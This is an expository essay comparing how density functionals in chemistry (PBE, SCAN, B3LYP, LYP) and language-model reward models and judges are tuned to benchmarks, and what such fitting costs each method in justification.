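# When fitting to benchmarks costs a method its justification: density functionals compared with reward models and judges

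## Density functionals, reward models and judges: the background

Density functional theory (DFT) is a method for calculating the energy of atoms, molecules and solids from their electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. Chemists and materials scientists use it to predict which structures are stable, how much energy a reaction releases and how far apart atoms are in a crystal. It rests on a 1964 proof that a rule exists for getting the exact lowest energy from the density. Nobody knows that rule in a form a computer can evaluate efficiently, so every practical calculation uses an approximation. Many approximations contain constants that their designers adjusted until the results matched known energies.

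Developers of language models do something similar. They want answers that people find good, but nobody can write "good" down as a formula, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, or they ask a language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. They compare reward models and judges on benchmarks, collections of test cases with trusted answers. In both fields, people tune a stand-in until it agrees with reference data and then rely on it for cases the data did not contain. Chemists have long argued over what a method loses when it is tuned this way. The two literatures developed separately, so we can only infer whether the chemists' argument applies to reward models, and the comparison may fail in places.

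### What DFT computes

Electrons obey the Schrödinger equation. Its solution for N electrons is a wave function, which depends on the positions of all the electrons at once and so has 3N coordinates, plus a spin for each electron. The solution of lowest energy is the ground state, and a large part of chemistry concerns ground states. Even a very crude description of the wave function, with three values per coordinate, takes 27 numbers for one electron, about 2 × 10^14 for ten and about 10^143 for a hundred. Symmetry and clever methods reduce these figures, but the computation needed for an exact solution still grows exponentially with the number of electrons, as Akashi, Sogal and Burke (2025) explain in *Can machines learn density functionals?*. Density functional theory (DFT) instead uses the electron density, which has three coordinates however many electrons there are, and the computation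 for a standard DFT calculation grows only as the cube of their number. The method spread because of this saving. *Density methods*, Nobel Prize Outreach's short note on Walter Kohn's share of the 1998 chemistry prize, attributes its wide use to a simplicity that lets chemists treat fairly large molecules.

Hohenberg and Kohn (1964), in *Inhomogeneous Electron Gas*, proved that for ground states the density contains all the essential information in the wave function. This is far from obvious, because the wave function describes how the position of each electron depends on all the others, and the density averages over this dependence.

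The external potential v(x) describes the pull of the atomic nuclei on an electron at the point x, and n(x) is the electron density there. By the first theorem, the ground-state density determines v up to an additive constant. Adding up the density over all space gives the number of electrons. The potential and the number of electrons specify the whole problem, so the density determines the energy and everything else about the system.

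The proof is short. Suppose two potentials v and v′, differing by more than a constant, had the same ground-state density n, with lowest energies E and E′. Their ground-state wave functions must differ, because they solve different equations. The wave function of the first problem is then a wrong guess for the second, and a wrong guess always gives too high an energy, so E′ is less than E plus the integral of (v′ − v)n. Exchanging the roles of the two gives E less than E′ plus the integral of (v − v′)n. When one adds the two inequalities the integrals cancel, leaving E + E′ < E + E′, which is impossible. (The argument assumes that each ground state is unique; later work removed the restriction.)

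The second theorem turns this into a recipe for the energy. There is a functional F, a rule that takes a whole density and returns one number, such that for every admissible density

E[n] = F[n] + ∫ v(x) n(x) dx ≥ E₀,

where E₀ is the true ground-state energy and the two sides are equal when n is the true ground-state density. To find the energy one tries densities and keeps the lowest result. F does not contain v, so the same F serves for a water molecule and a copper crystal. For this reason physicists call it universal.

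Mel Levy and Elliott Lieb later gave F a more concrete definition, which Toulouse (2022) sets out in *Review of approximations for the exchange-correlation energy in density-functional theory*. F[n] is the lowest sum of kinetic energy and mutual repulsion energy among all wave functions with the density n. The bound above follows almost immediately, because searching all wave functions together gives the same minimum as finding the lowest energy for each density and then comparing densities. However, the definition is useless for calculating F, because it brings back the search through wave functions that DFT was meant to avoid. Hohenberg and Kohn wrote in 1964 that most of the difficulty of the many-electron problem lies in determining F, and there is still no explicit formula for it in terms of the density.

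### The part that needs approximating

Kohn and Sham (1965), in *Self-Consistent Equations Including Exchange and Correlation Effects*, made the theory practical by leaving much less to guess. They imagined a second system of electrons that do not repel one another but have the same density as the real ones. For such electrons the equations are easy. One can then split F into three terms:

F[n] = Ts[n] + EH[n] + Exc[n].

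Ts is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons, and EH is the ordinary electrostatic repulsion of the charge cloud with itself. A program calculates both exactly. Exc, the exchange-correlation energy, is whatever remains. It covers the tendency of electrons with the same spin to keep apart, the other ways electrons avoid each other, and the difference between the real kinetic energy and Ts. As Toulouse notes, it is the only term left to approximate.

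A calculation starts from a guessed density, works out the effective potential that a single electron would feel in it, solves the one-electron equations in that potential, and adds up the results to get a new density. It repeats these steps until the density stops changing. This final density, called the self-consistent density, minimises the energy under the approximation in use. An error in Exc therefore distorts the energy calculated for a given density and, through the effective potential, can also produce the wrong density.

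The oldest approximation for Exc treats each small region of a molecule as part of a uniform electron gas with the same density, whose energy physicists know very well. This local-density approximation is exact for the uniform gas and close to exact where the density varies slowly, but in molecules it varies more sharply. More elaborate formulas therefore also account for how steeply the density changes, or mix in some of the exchange energy computed from the one-electron solutions. Small errors matter because a reaction energy is a small difference between large totals. The usual goal, "chemical accuracy", is an error of about one kilocalorie per mole.

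Akashi and colleagues describe two ways of setting the constants in such formulas. John Perdew, Kieron Burke and Matthias Ernzerhof took the constants in their PBE functional from known properties of the exact functional. Axel Becke chose the three constants of a hybrid functional to reproduce the measured energies of about a hundred reactions.

### What the theorems leave uncovered

Neither Becke's route nor PBE's keeps the guarantee of the two theorems, because the theorems concern the exact functional. Once an approximate Exc goes into the split, the inequality no longer holds. The lowest energy the program finds may lie above or below the true energy, and the density it finds there need not be the true one. This applies both to the local-density approximation, whose makers used no data on molecules, and to a formula with fifty fitted constants. "Fitting voids the theorem" therefore fails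 as an objection, because the theorem never covered any usable approximation. If fitting takes away some support for a method, it must be a weaker kind of support, and it helps to separate three kinds.

Hohenberg and Kohn proved that the functional F exists, so there is something to approximate. Their proof supports every approximate functional equally, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. But it does provide a fixed target, because two people who disagree about the energy of a molecule are disagreeing about a number that exists.

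A proved property is a fact about the exact functional that an approximation shares. For instance, the definition of F implies that the correlation part of the energy is never positive, and a designer can choose a formula that never makes it positive either. Such properties are appealing because they hold even for substances nobody has yet made. However, many formulas can have the same proved properties and still give different results for a given molecule.

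A test record is a method's success on cases outside the fit. Akashi and colleagues mention an early example from 1996, in which David Tozer, Victoria Ingamells and Nicholas Handy trained a neural network on accurate data for small molecules and then tested the resulting functional on molecules not used in training. This is ordinary inductive evidence, and its strength depends on how much the next case resembles those already tried. That resemblance is hard to judge beforehand for machine-learned functionals. Akashi and colleagues even say that one learns whether a system lay inside a model's domain only after applying the model to it.

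Fitting does not necessarily destroy any of these. Becke's 1988 exchange functional has one constant, which he fitted to the energies of six rare-gas atoms, yet its form still satisfies several exact conditions. Proved properties are at risk when a designer makes a formula flexible enough for the fit to break them and does nothing to prevent it.

The risk to the test record is easier to overlook, because a score looks the same whether or not the benchmark influenced the formula. A formula's agreement with the data it was fitted to shows little beyond its flexibility. Choosing among formulas by their scores has a similar effect, even when nobody adjusts a constant. If a group tries fifty formulas and publishes the one that scores best on a benchmark, part of the winner's lead is luck, and the benchmark has in effect become fitting data, so the score is no longer independent evidence.

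### Reward models

A language model responds to a prompt by sampling from a probability distribution over possible responses. When developers train it further by trial and error, they call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. This training needs a score for each response, but most chatbot requests don't come with one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to show annotators a prompt with two responses and have them mark the one they prefer. People find this much easier than assigning consistent grades. Even when annotators do give grades, say from 1 to 5, developers commonly keep only which response was preferred and discard the size of the difference.

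The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number r for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is much older than language models, links the numbers to the choices. For responses a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If a and b have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. If a scores 1 higher than b, its chance of winning is 73 per cent, and if it scores 3 higher, the chance is 95 per cent. Conversely, if annotators choose a over b three times out of four, the score difference that fits is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

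Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the internal settings that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 contributes a term of about 0.13, while a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin contributes about 2.13, so the fitting concentrates on the mistakes. Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes no predictions, and a score of 4 on one prompt is not obviously better than a score of 2 on another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that real data may violate the procedure's assumption that preferences come from underlying scores in this way.

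Lambert also covers reward models that predict whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether each step towards it is sound. Somebody can check the labels these models learn from, whereas a preference model's labels record what someone liked.

A fitted reward model has two main uses. One is training. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well, over and over. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, so developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

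average of r − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed, and β sets how strongly any change is penalized. The other use, best-of-N sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, notes that developers apply this method mostly to reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics.

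In both uses, a program searches for whatever maximises the fitted score, much as a DFT program searches for the density that minimises the approximate energy. The score being maximised is a proxy reward because it stands in for what the developers actually want.

### Judges and benchmarks

A judge is a language model that is given instructions, a prompt and two responses, and asked which response is better. It needs no special output layer and often no extra training. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under these instructions, the model should weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, explain its verdict briefly, and then name a winner or declare a tie. Because the order might still sway the verdict, a tester can present the pair in both orders, as the sample code in *Activation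 Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) does. Some developers fine-tune a model specifically for judging. But even an untrained judge has settings that somebody chose, such as the wording of the instructions, and a developer who keeps the wording that scores best on a benchmark is fitting the judge to that benchmark.

Judges also produce data. Human preferences are expensive, so developers often let a judge label the pairs from which a reward model then learns.

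The standard test works the same way for reward models and judges. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher. A judge instead names the better response. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, reported by subject (chat and safety, for example), and random guessing would score about 50 per cent. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also measures accuracy, and compares it with how well reward models perform in best-of-N sampling and in training, which is what people want them for.

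Pairwise accuracy is a coarser measure than those chemists use. A DFT benchmark reports how far a functional's energies are from reference values, in kilocalories per mole. Pairwise accuracy records only which response the reward model scored higher, so a model that ranks every pair correctly by a narrow margin gets the same result as one that does so by a wide margin. Chemists take their reference data from experiments or computationally demanding wave-function calculations, both of which estimate a quantity that the theory defines independently of any functional. The labels in a preference benchmark come from the judgement of humans or, in some cases, a strong language model, so perfect agreement shows that a reward model matches those judges but not that their judgement is good.

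For any functional, reward model or judge tuned in this way, one can ask which proved properties survived the tuning and whether any test remains that played no part in it. For reward models and judges, one first has to ask whether there is anything exact for them to approximate. Hohenberg and Kohn settled that question for density functionals in 1964, when they proved that an exact functional exists.

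## PBE and SCAN: functionals built from proved properties

Designers can set the constants of a density functional without using data on chemical bonds, as they did for PBE and SCAN. They rely on exact constraints, which are properties proved for the exact functional, and on norms, which are simple systems with accurately known energies, such as the uniform electron gas. PBE and SCAN therefore show how much justification a functional can have before anyone fits it to molecules, and so how much the fitting could take away.

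### The four constants of PBE

PBE treats exchange, the energy effect of same-spin electrons keeping apart, separately from correlation, which covers the rest. Besides the density n at each point, it uses the steepness of the density there, through the dimensionless number

s = |∇n| / (2kn), where k = (3π²n)^(1/3).

In a uniform gas s is zero, and in real systems the values that matter run from 0 to about 3. Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof (1996), in *Generalized Gradient Approximation Made Simple*, took the local-density exchange energy at each point and multiplied it by an enhancement factor,

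F(s) = 1 + κ − κ / (1 + μs²/κ).

F equals 1 in the uniform gas, so PBE is exact for exchange there. As s grows, F rises at a rate that depends on μ and levels off at 1 + κ. With PBE's constants, F is 1.17 at s = 1 and 1.57 at s = 3. A second formula, with constants β and γ, corrects the correlation energy in a similar way.

All four constants come from theory. For a density that varies slowly in space, β ≈ 0.0667 is the coefficient of the first gradient correction to the correlation energy. The value of γ, (1 − ln 2)/π² ≈ 0.0311, comes from squeezing a density into an ever smaller volume. The exact correlation energy then approaches a constant, while the local-density value falls to minus infinity, and this γ makes the correction cancel the divergence. The local-density approximation already describes very well how a uniform gas responds to a small disturbance, so Perdew and his co-authors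 made the gradient corrections to exchange and correlation cancel in that case, which requires μ = βπ²/3 ≈ 0.2195. Elliott Lieb and Stephen Oxford proved that the exchange-correlation energy can never be more negative than a fixed multiple of the local-density exchange energy. PBE satisfies their bound if F never exceeds 1.804, so κ is set to 0.804.

The proofs do not fully determine PBE, however. The Lieb–Oxford bound only sets a ceiling on F, so a smaller κ would satisfy it too. The formula for F is also a choice, which Akashi and colleagues call the artificial aspect of the construction. Becke had earlier proposed the same formula with constants taken from data, κ = 0.967 and μ = 0.235. His F differs little from PBE's where s is small (it is 1.19 at s = 1), but it levels off at 1.967, above the ceiling, so in this instance taking the constants from data made the formula violate a proved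 property.

The designers also had to choose among the constraints, because no formula that uses only the density and its gradient can satisfy them all. For slowly varying densities, the exact exchange energy requires μ = 10/81 ≈ 0.123. Kaplan, Levy and Perdew (2022) point out in *Predictive Power of the Exact Constraints and Appropriate Norms* that PBE's value is about 1.78 times as large. Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof kept the conditions they considered "energetically significant", which is a judgement about real substances. A later variant, PBEsol, uses 10/81. It predicts the spacing of atoms in crystals better than PBE does, but the energies of molecules much worse. Even the uniform gas involves some fitting, since the standard formulas for its correlation energy contain a few constants fitted to computer simulations of the gas.

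Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof tested PBE on the atomization energies of 20 small molecules, the energies needed to separate each molecule into atoms. PBE's average error was 7.9 kilocalories per mole, much lower than the local-density approximation's 31.4 but still far above the usual goal of about 1.

### SCAN and its norms

Sun, Ruzsinszky and Perdew (2015), in *Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional*, avoided the conflict between constraints by adding one more ingredient, the kinetic energy of the Kohn–Sham electrons at each point. They use it to calculate a number, α, that distinguishes kinds of bonding. It is 0 where a single orbital holds all the electrons (as in a covalent single bond), close to 1 in a metal, and much larger than 1 between weakly attracted molecules. The formula can then behave differently in each region.

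SCAN satisfies every constraint known at the time that a functional with these ingredients can satisfy, 17 in all. Six concern exchange, six correlation and five their sum. For instance, the correlation energy must be zero for a single electron, and the energy of two distant fragments must equal the sum of their separate energies. For two-electron densities, F must stay below 1.174, which PBE's F exceeds once s is above about 1. Kaplan and colleagues list four further constraints that functionals of this type cannot satisfy, because they depend on the density at widely separated points. One of these, which SCAN violates, is that an electron should not repel itself.

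Seventeen constraints still leave infinitely many possible formulas, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so they used norms to choose one. *Performance of the strongly constrained and appropriately normed density functional* (2018) describes a norm as appropriate if a functional of the given type should in principle be able to describe it. The hydrogen and helium atoms fixed two of SCAN's constants. Sun and colleagues fitted seven more to three kinds of data:

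- the energies of rare-gas atoms, extrapolated to very large atomic number;
- the repulsion between two argon atoms pushed to about half their normal distance;
- the surface energy of jellium, an electron gas that ends at a flat boundary.

Several sets of constants passed, and the developers chose the set with the largest value of one constant, because calculations on model metals suggested that this constant should not be small. They chose another constant only to keep the formula smooth.

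SCAN therefore also has fitted constants, but they were not fitted to any real bonded system. In an atom, each electron pushes others out of a region that stays close to it, so a formula that uses only local information can get exchange and correlation right separately. In a molecule, the exchange and correlation effects each spread over several atoms, and the formula gives a good total only because its errors in the two parts largely cancel. Kaplan and colleagues object to fitting on bonded systems because it relies on this cancellation, which nobody can control. Constants that depend on the cancellation in one class of molecules may fail in another.

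Sun and colleagues suspect that benchmarks influenced even TPSS, a 2003 functional with no constants fitted to molecules. They write that its complicated form, which dates from a time when atomization energies were the standard test, "may have been indirectly biased" by those energies. The same suspicion could apply to SCAN, since its developers had built and tested several related formulas before it.

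SCAN's developers compared it with PBE, PBEsol and M06-L, a functional with 35 constants fitted to chemical data. The figures are average absolute errors.

| Functional | Energies of 223 molecules (kcal/mol) | Reaction barriers (kcal/mol) | Weak attractions (kcal/mol) | Atomic spacing in 20 solids (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBE | 22.2 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 0.059 |
| PBEsol | 58.8 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 0.036 |
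| M06-L | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.069 |
| SCAN | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.016 |

SCAN comes close to M06-L on molecular energies and equals it on weak attractions, and its error for solids is about a quarter of M06-L's. M06-L is clearly better for reaction barriers, but its designers fitted it partly to barriers and weak attractions, so its results in those two columns are weaker evidence of how it would do on new cases.

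### What a satisfied constraint guarantees

A formula can satisfy a constraint for every density and still be badly wrong. The Hartree–Fock method treats exchange exactly but leaves out correlation. Its correlation energy is therefore zero for every density, which satisfies the constraints that correlation energy is never positive and is zero for a single electron. Yet its average error for the atomization energies of six representative molecules is 6.3 electronvolts, or about 145 kilocalories per mole, according to Kaplan and colleagues.

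Satisfying many constraints narrows the choice of functional but does not limit how large its error can be. PBE and PBEsol are both built on constraints and norms, and their average errors on the same 223 molecules are 22 and 59 kilocalories per mole. Perdew, Ruzsinszky and colleagues acknowledge in *Gedanken Densities and Exact Constraints in Density Functional Theory* (2014) that a functional of SCAN's type that met every possible constraint would still not be guaranteed to work, and that testing is always necessary. Their more modest argument is that constraints control how a formula behaves in extreme limits, which can subtly improve its results for ordinary systems too.

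Kaplan and colleagues argue that functionals satisfying more constraints predict unfamiliar systems better. They compare PBE with BLYP, a functional popular in chemistry that combines Becke's 1988 exchange with the correlation formula of Lee, Yang and Parr (LYP). BLYP is more accurate for the atomization energies of small molecules, with an average error of 4.7 kilocalories per mole against PBE's 8.6. But PBE is more accurate across 55 test sets, with a weighted error of 13.8 against BLYP's 21.1. SCAN correctly predicts that ice is less dense than liquid water, which PBE and BLYP do not.

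This evidence is suggestive, but it also consists of test results, and the functionals differ in more than their constraints. On the same 55 sets, the heavily fitted B97M-V has the lowest error, 5.5, among functionals of SCAN's general type, although it does much worse than its constraint-based rivals on a subset of artificial molecules. Accuracy also does not always rise with the number of constraints. *Construction of meta-GGA functionals through restoration of exact constraint adherence* (2021) describes r²SCAN, a smoother version of SCAN that makes calculations more efficient. r²SCAN satisfies one fewer constraint than SCAN, but Kaplan and colleagues report that it predicts the formation energies of solids better.

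### Fitted functionals on realistic densities

Many chemists use functionals whose designers paid little attention to constraints. They have successfully applied one of these, LYP, in more than 100,000 studies, even though its formula can violate a constraint by giving a positive correlation energy. Pederson and Burke (2023) try to explain this success in *The difference between molecules and materials*.

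The constraint is that the correlation energy, a sum over all space, must not be positive. Designers usually ensure this by making the contribution at every point zero or negative. That is sufficient but not necessary, because negative contributions in some places can outweigh positive ones elsewhere. The contribution at a point is also not unique, since adding a term that sums to zero can change the local values without changing the total. To show that a functional breaks the constraint, one has to find a density for which the total is positive.

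Pederson and Burke found that LYP's local contribution can turn positive once s reaches 1.74. They then constructed a two-electron density that ripples outwards from the centre, with s around 2 through most of it. For this density, LYP gives a correlation energy of +85 millihartree (about +53 kilocalories per mole), which is physically impossible. PBE gives −21 millihartree. The density is smooth and mathematically acceptable, but no atom or molecule has one like it. For example, it lacks the sharp peaks that real densities have at the nuclei.

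Pederson and Burke therefore draw a second distinction, between all densities and realistic ones. In atoms, values of s above 2 occur mostly in the thin outer tail, which contributes very little energy. Bonding reduces these regions further, because the density is flatter between the atoms. They conjecture that LYP never gives a positive correlation energy for the ground state of a real, roughly neutral system.

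Pederson and Burke then tested hundreds of functionals against six constraints, searching a grid of possible local values for violations. PBE and SCAN passed all six, including several that their designers had not imposed. The norms seem to be partly responsible. When they raised one of SCAN's norm-fitted constants from 0.029 to above 0.2, the functional began to violate a constraint it had satisfied. Many fitted functionals failed somewhere on the grid, but often only at large s. In B3LYP, a popular hybrid that contains LYP, the local correlation contribution does not turn positive as long as s is below 2.13.

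To see whether these failures matter, Pederson and Burke tested functionals on 35 densities, those of the atoms from hydrogen to argon and their positive ions, each stretched or compressed by 50 different factors. The functionals satisfied all six constraints every time. Pederson and Burke also removed from B3LYP the contributions that can violate the constraints, and its average error for ionization energies changed by only 0.1 kilocalories per mole. The tests covered only light atoms and their ions, so for molecules the conclusion depends on the argument about s and on long experience with LYP, which has never produced a positive correlation energy in practice.

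Pederson and Burke think this agreement arises partly because large sets of accurate molecular data impose the relevant constraints implicitly. A formula that badly broke those constraints for real molecules would fit the data poorly. Fitted functionals also satisfy some constraints because of the variables they use. Designers originally chose variables such as s because they make certain scaling rules easy to satisfy.

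Forcing the constraints on a fitted functional may make it less accurate for molecules. Pederson and Burke cite three machine-learning projects that trained functionals on molecular data while imposing many constraints at every point. On molecular benchmarks, these functionals scored about as well as functionals built without molecular data, and worse than the best fitted ones. Some closely resembled SCAN. A likely reason is that the pointwise conditions are stricter than the constraints themselves and exclude formulas that would work well for real molecules. But these functionals also differ from ordinary fitted ones in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap the constraints caused.

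### Violations and energy errors

Pederson and Burke mostly counted violations. Khanna, Kanungo and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Local Condition Violations on Energy Computations in DFT*, measured their size in real molecules and asked whether larger violations go with larger errors. Their index for a given condition is

∫ g(r) n(r) dr / ∫ n(r) dr,

where g(r) is the amount by which the functional breaks the pointwise condition at r, and zero where it satisfies it. Weighting by the density means that a violation in the nearly empty tail of a molecule counts for little.

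They applied the index to nine functionals of PBE's general type, six of them fitted, using 96 molecules and a separate set of 25 reactions. The fitted functionals violated all six conditions to some extent. This is compatible with Pederson and Burke's results for atoms, since a functional can violate a condition at individual points without making the total wrong.

For total energies, Khanna and colleagues did find a link between violations and errors. Violation of one condition accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in percentage error between molecules with the fitted functional BP86, and 24 per cent with BLYP. For SOGGA11, which has 18 fitted constants, there was a strong relation for another condition, but molecules with larger violations had smaller errors.

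There was no link for atomization energies and at best a weak one for reaction energies. These results matter more to chemists, who nearly always need the difference between two total energies, in which much of the error cancels. Each comparison was also between molecules using the same functional, so even the strong result for BP86 does not show that a functional with fewer violations would be more accurate.

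The two studies disagree about PBE. Khanna and colleagues report nonzero violations of three conditions, while Pederson and Burke found none and derived algebraically that PBE satisfies one of the three. If Pederson and Burke's derivation is right, the nonzero index for that condition must come from how Khanna and colleagues calculated it. The puzzling SOGGA11 result also deserves some caution, because it concerns the same condition.

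### How much there was to lose

For ordinary molecules, a fitted functional loses little of the support that proved properties provide. LYP lacks a guarantee that PBE has, but the known failure involves a density that chemists will not encounter, and the guarantee never limited how large PBE's error could be for a given molecule. But for solids, accurate reference data are scarce, and Pederson and Burke argue that the uniform-gas limit substitutes for them by ensuring at least moderate accuracy. A functional that is fitted to molecules and gives up this limit loses one of the few reasons to trust it for a metal.

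Fitting can weaken the test record more. SCAN's error of 5.7 kilocalories per mole on 223 molecules is good evidence of its accuracy on other molecules, because its designers used no molecules to set its constants. A functional fitted to molecular energies loses some of this evidence even if it still satisfies the constraints. CASE21, a machine-learned functional that Pederson and Burke examined, satisfies all six of their constraints, but its designers trained it on data, so it still needs testing on molecules not used in the training.

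## B3LYP and the Hubbard U: one constant, fitted or derived

SCAN has both derived and fitted constants, which makes it hard to tell what either kind contributes to its results. Two popular corrections to approximate functionals allow a cleaner comparison, because their formulas stay much the same when the source of the constant changes. A hybrid functional such as B3LYP replaces a fraction of the approximate exchange energy with exact exchange, and that fraction can come from measured energies or from a theoretical argument. The Hubbard U sets the size of a penalty that stops electrons in certain solids from spreading over too many atoms, and its value can come from a measurement or a calculation.

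### Becke's three constants

Becke justified mixing in exact exchange with the adiabatic connection, a thought experiment that increases the repulsion between electrons from zero to full strength while adjusting the external potential to keep the density fixed. Exc is the average of an exchange-correlation energy over all strengths λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only exchange remains, and a program can calculate it exactly from the one-electron solutions. Density-based formulas are more reliable near λ = 1, where each electron keeps the others out of a deeper and more compact region around itself. Becke's first hybrid assumed a straight line between the two ends, which gives them equal weight. Casida (2026), in *Axel Dieter Becke*, regards this equal split as only a crude first guess.

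Later in 1993 Becke replaced the guess with three adjustable constants:

Exc = Exc(LDA) + 0.20 [Ex(exact) − Ex(LDA)] + 0.72 ΔEx + 0.81 ΔEc.

LDA is the local-density approximation. ΔEx is the gradient correction for exchange from Becke's 1988 functional, and ΔEc is the gradient correction for correlation from PW91, which John Perdew and Yue Wang built without fitting it to molecules. The constants came from a least-squares fit to 56 atomization energies, 42 ionization energies and 8 proton affinities (the energy released when a molecule picks up a proton), according to *Absorption and Fluorescence Properties of Oligothiophene Biomarkers* (2009). Toulouse adds the total energies of light atoms to the list. The resulting functional is B3PW91, and Casida puts its error for atomization energies at about 5 kilocalories per mole.

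B3PW91 keeps the correct uniform-gas limit after this fit. In a uniform gas, both gradient corrections vanish and the local approximation to exchange is exact, so the formula is correct for any values of the three constants. Perdew, Ernzerhof and Burke (1996) point out in *Rationale for mixing exact exchange with density functional approximations* that this holds for B3PW91 but not for B3LYP.

B3LYP came about because the developers of Gaussian, a widely used chemistry program, wanted Becke's hybrid before they had programmed PW91 correlation. Michael Frisch, one of the developers, substituted LYP for PW91 and kept Becke's three constants. LYP has no separate local part, so he used 81 per cent LYP and 19 per cent VWN, a local formula. Casida reports a colleague's memory of Becke exclaiming, "They LYPified my functional!" Becke was not entirely pleased, because most people who use B3LYP cite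 his 1993 paper for it.

*Hartree-Fock & Density Functional Theory* (2020) observes that a change this large would normally call for a new fit, and calls the choice of VWN formula a probable mistake. The VWN paper contains two versions of the formula, and Gaussian used the one that reproduces a cruder theory of the electron gas. Frisch replied that the choice hardly affects predictions. Some other programs use the better version, so "B3LYP" can mean slightly different functionals.

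Frisch also defended keeping the constants. If they had real physical content, he reasoned, the same values should work with other functionals of the same type. He tried them with LYP and found a similar improvement in energies. They also improved molecular structures and vibrational frequencies, and worked well for ionization energies and electron affinities. The results for structures and frequencies are better evidence than a good score on Becke's own data, because neither was used in the fit. The ionization energies are weaker evidence because Becke had fitted to 42 of them, although Frisch described the fit as one to dissociation energies alone.

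The best share of exact exchange also appears to depend on the functional it is combined with. In 1996 Becke reduced his formula to a single constant, and the fitted value was 0.16 with one gradient functional and 0.28 with another. Frisch's test therefore supports a moderate share of exact exchange for a family of functionals, but not 0.20 specifically.

### The argument for one quarter

Perdew, Ernzerhof and Burke wanted a physical explanation for the share that such fits kept producing. They started with an approximate functional and added a correction at each strength of repulsion,

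[Ex(exact) − Ex(approximate)] (1 − λ)^(n−1),

where n is a whole number. At λ = 0 the correction replaces approximate exchange with exact exchange, and at λ = 1 it has disappeared. Its average over λ is the exchange difference multiplied by 1/n, so the share of exact exchange is 1/n. What remains is to decide how quickly the correction should fade.

Their answer uses perturbation theory, which builds up the effect of the repulsion as a series in powers of λ. They argued that n should be the lowest order that realistically describes how the exact energy changes with λ. If the energy follows a straight line, n is 2 and the share is one half, as in Becke's first hybrid. If it follows a cubic curve, n is 4. For 32 small molecules, fourth-order perturbation theory gives atomization energies with an average error of only 2.6 kilocalories per mole, so they chose n = 4 and a share of one quarter.

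They tested the result on 19 molecules. PW91 alone had an average error of 8.4 kilocalories per mole, and PW91 with a quarter of exact exchange had 3.1. For nitrogen, the calculated energy fell from 242 to 225, closer to the measured 229. But for lithium fluoride it fell from 137 to 130, further from the measured 139.

This is a rather loose derivation. The choice of n = 4 depends on how well perturbation theory had reproduced measured energies, and the three physicists already knew roughly which number they needed to explain. But n is a whole number, so the nearest alternatives to one quarter were one third and one fifth, which left little room for tuning. The hybrid's own errors also did not enter the choice. In *Physical Origin of the One-Quarter Exact Exchange in Density Functional Theory*, Bernardi later derived the same fraction from the exchange energy of a pair of electrons in an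 electron gas. This gives the value some support, although Bernardi also knew the target in advance.

Unlike Becke's fitted value of 0.20, the derivation also indicates where the constant should fail. When several electron arrangements have nearly the same energy, perturbation theory converges slowly, n becomes large and the proper share of exact exchange approaches zero. Ozone is a partial example. Perdew and colleagues cite calculations in which a gradient functional alone described its shape and vibrations better than a hybrid with 20 or 25 per cent exact exchange. In a highly charged ion, such as krypton stripped of 26 electrons, exchange dominates and the right share is 100 per cent.

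### B3LYP outside its fit

Fitting improves accuracy for small molecules. Ernzerhof and Scuseria (1999), in *Assessment of the Perdew–Burke–Ernzerhof Exchange-Correlation Functional*, found that PBE had larger systematic errors than the common fitted functionals for the atomization energies of G2, a standard set of molecules. B3LYP is less reliable for substances unlike those in Becke's data.

The uniform gas is the clearest case. For a gas about as dense as the conduction electrons in aluminium, the published formulas give a B3LYP correlation energy of about −34 millihartree per electron. The accurate value is about −45, so B3LYP misses about a quarter of it, or 7 kilocalories per mole for every electron. Gaussian mistakenly used a version of VWN that overestimates the correlation energy, which slightly reduces the shortfall. With the better version, B3LYP would miss nearly a third. The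 error comes entirely from the swap to LYP, not from Becke's fit. Frisch knew that LYP was wrong for the uniform gas but accepted it, reasoning that the helium atom, which LYP was designed to get right, is more like a molecule.

The error matters in simple metals because their conduction electrons behave much like a uniform gas. B3LYP's exact exchange causes another problem, which other hybrids share. Toulouse notes that hybrids tend to worsen results for systems with small energy gaps, such as those with stretched bonds or transition metals, because they disturb a useful cancellation between errors in exchange and correlation.

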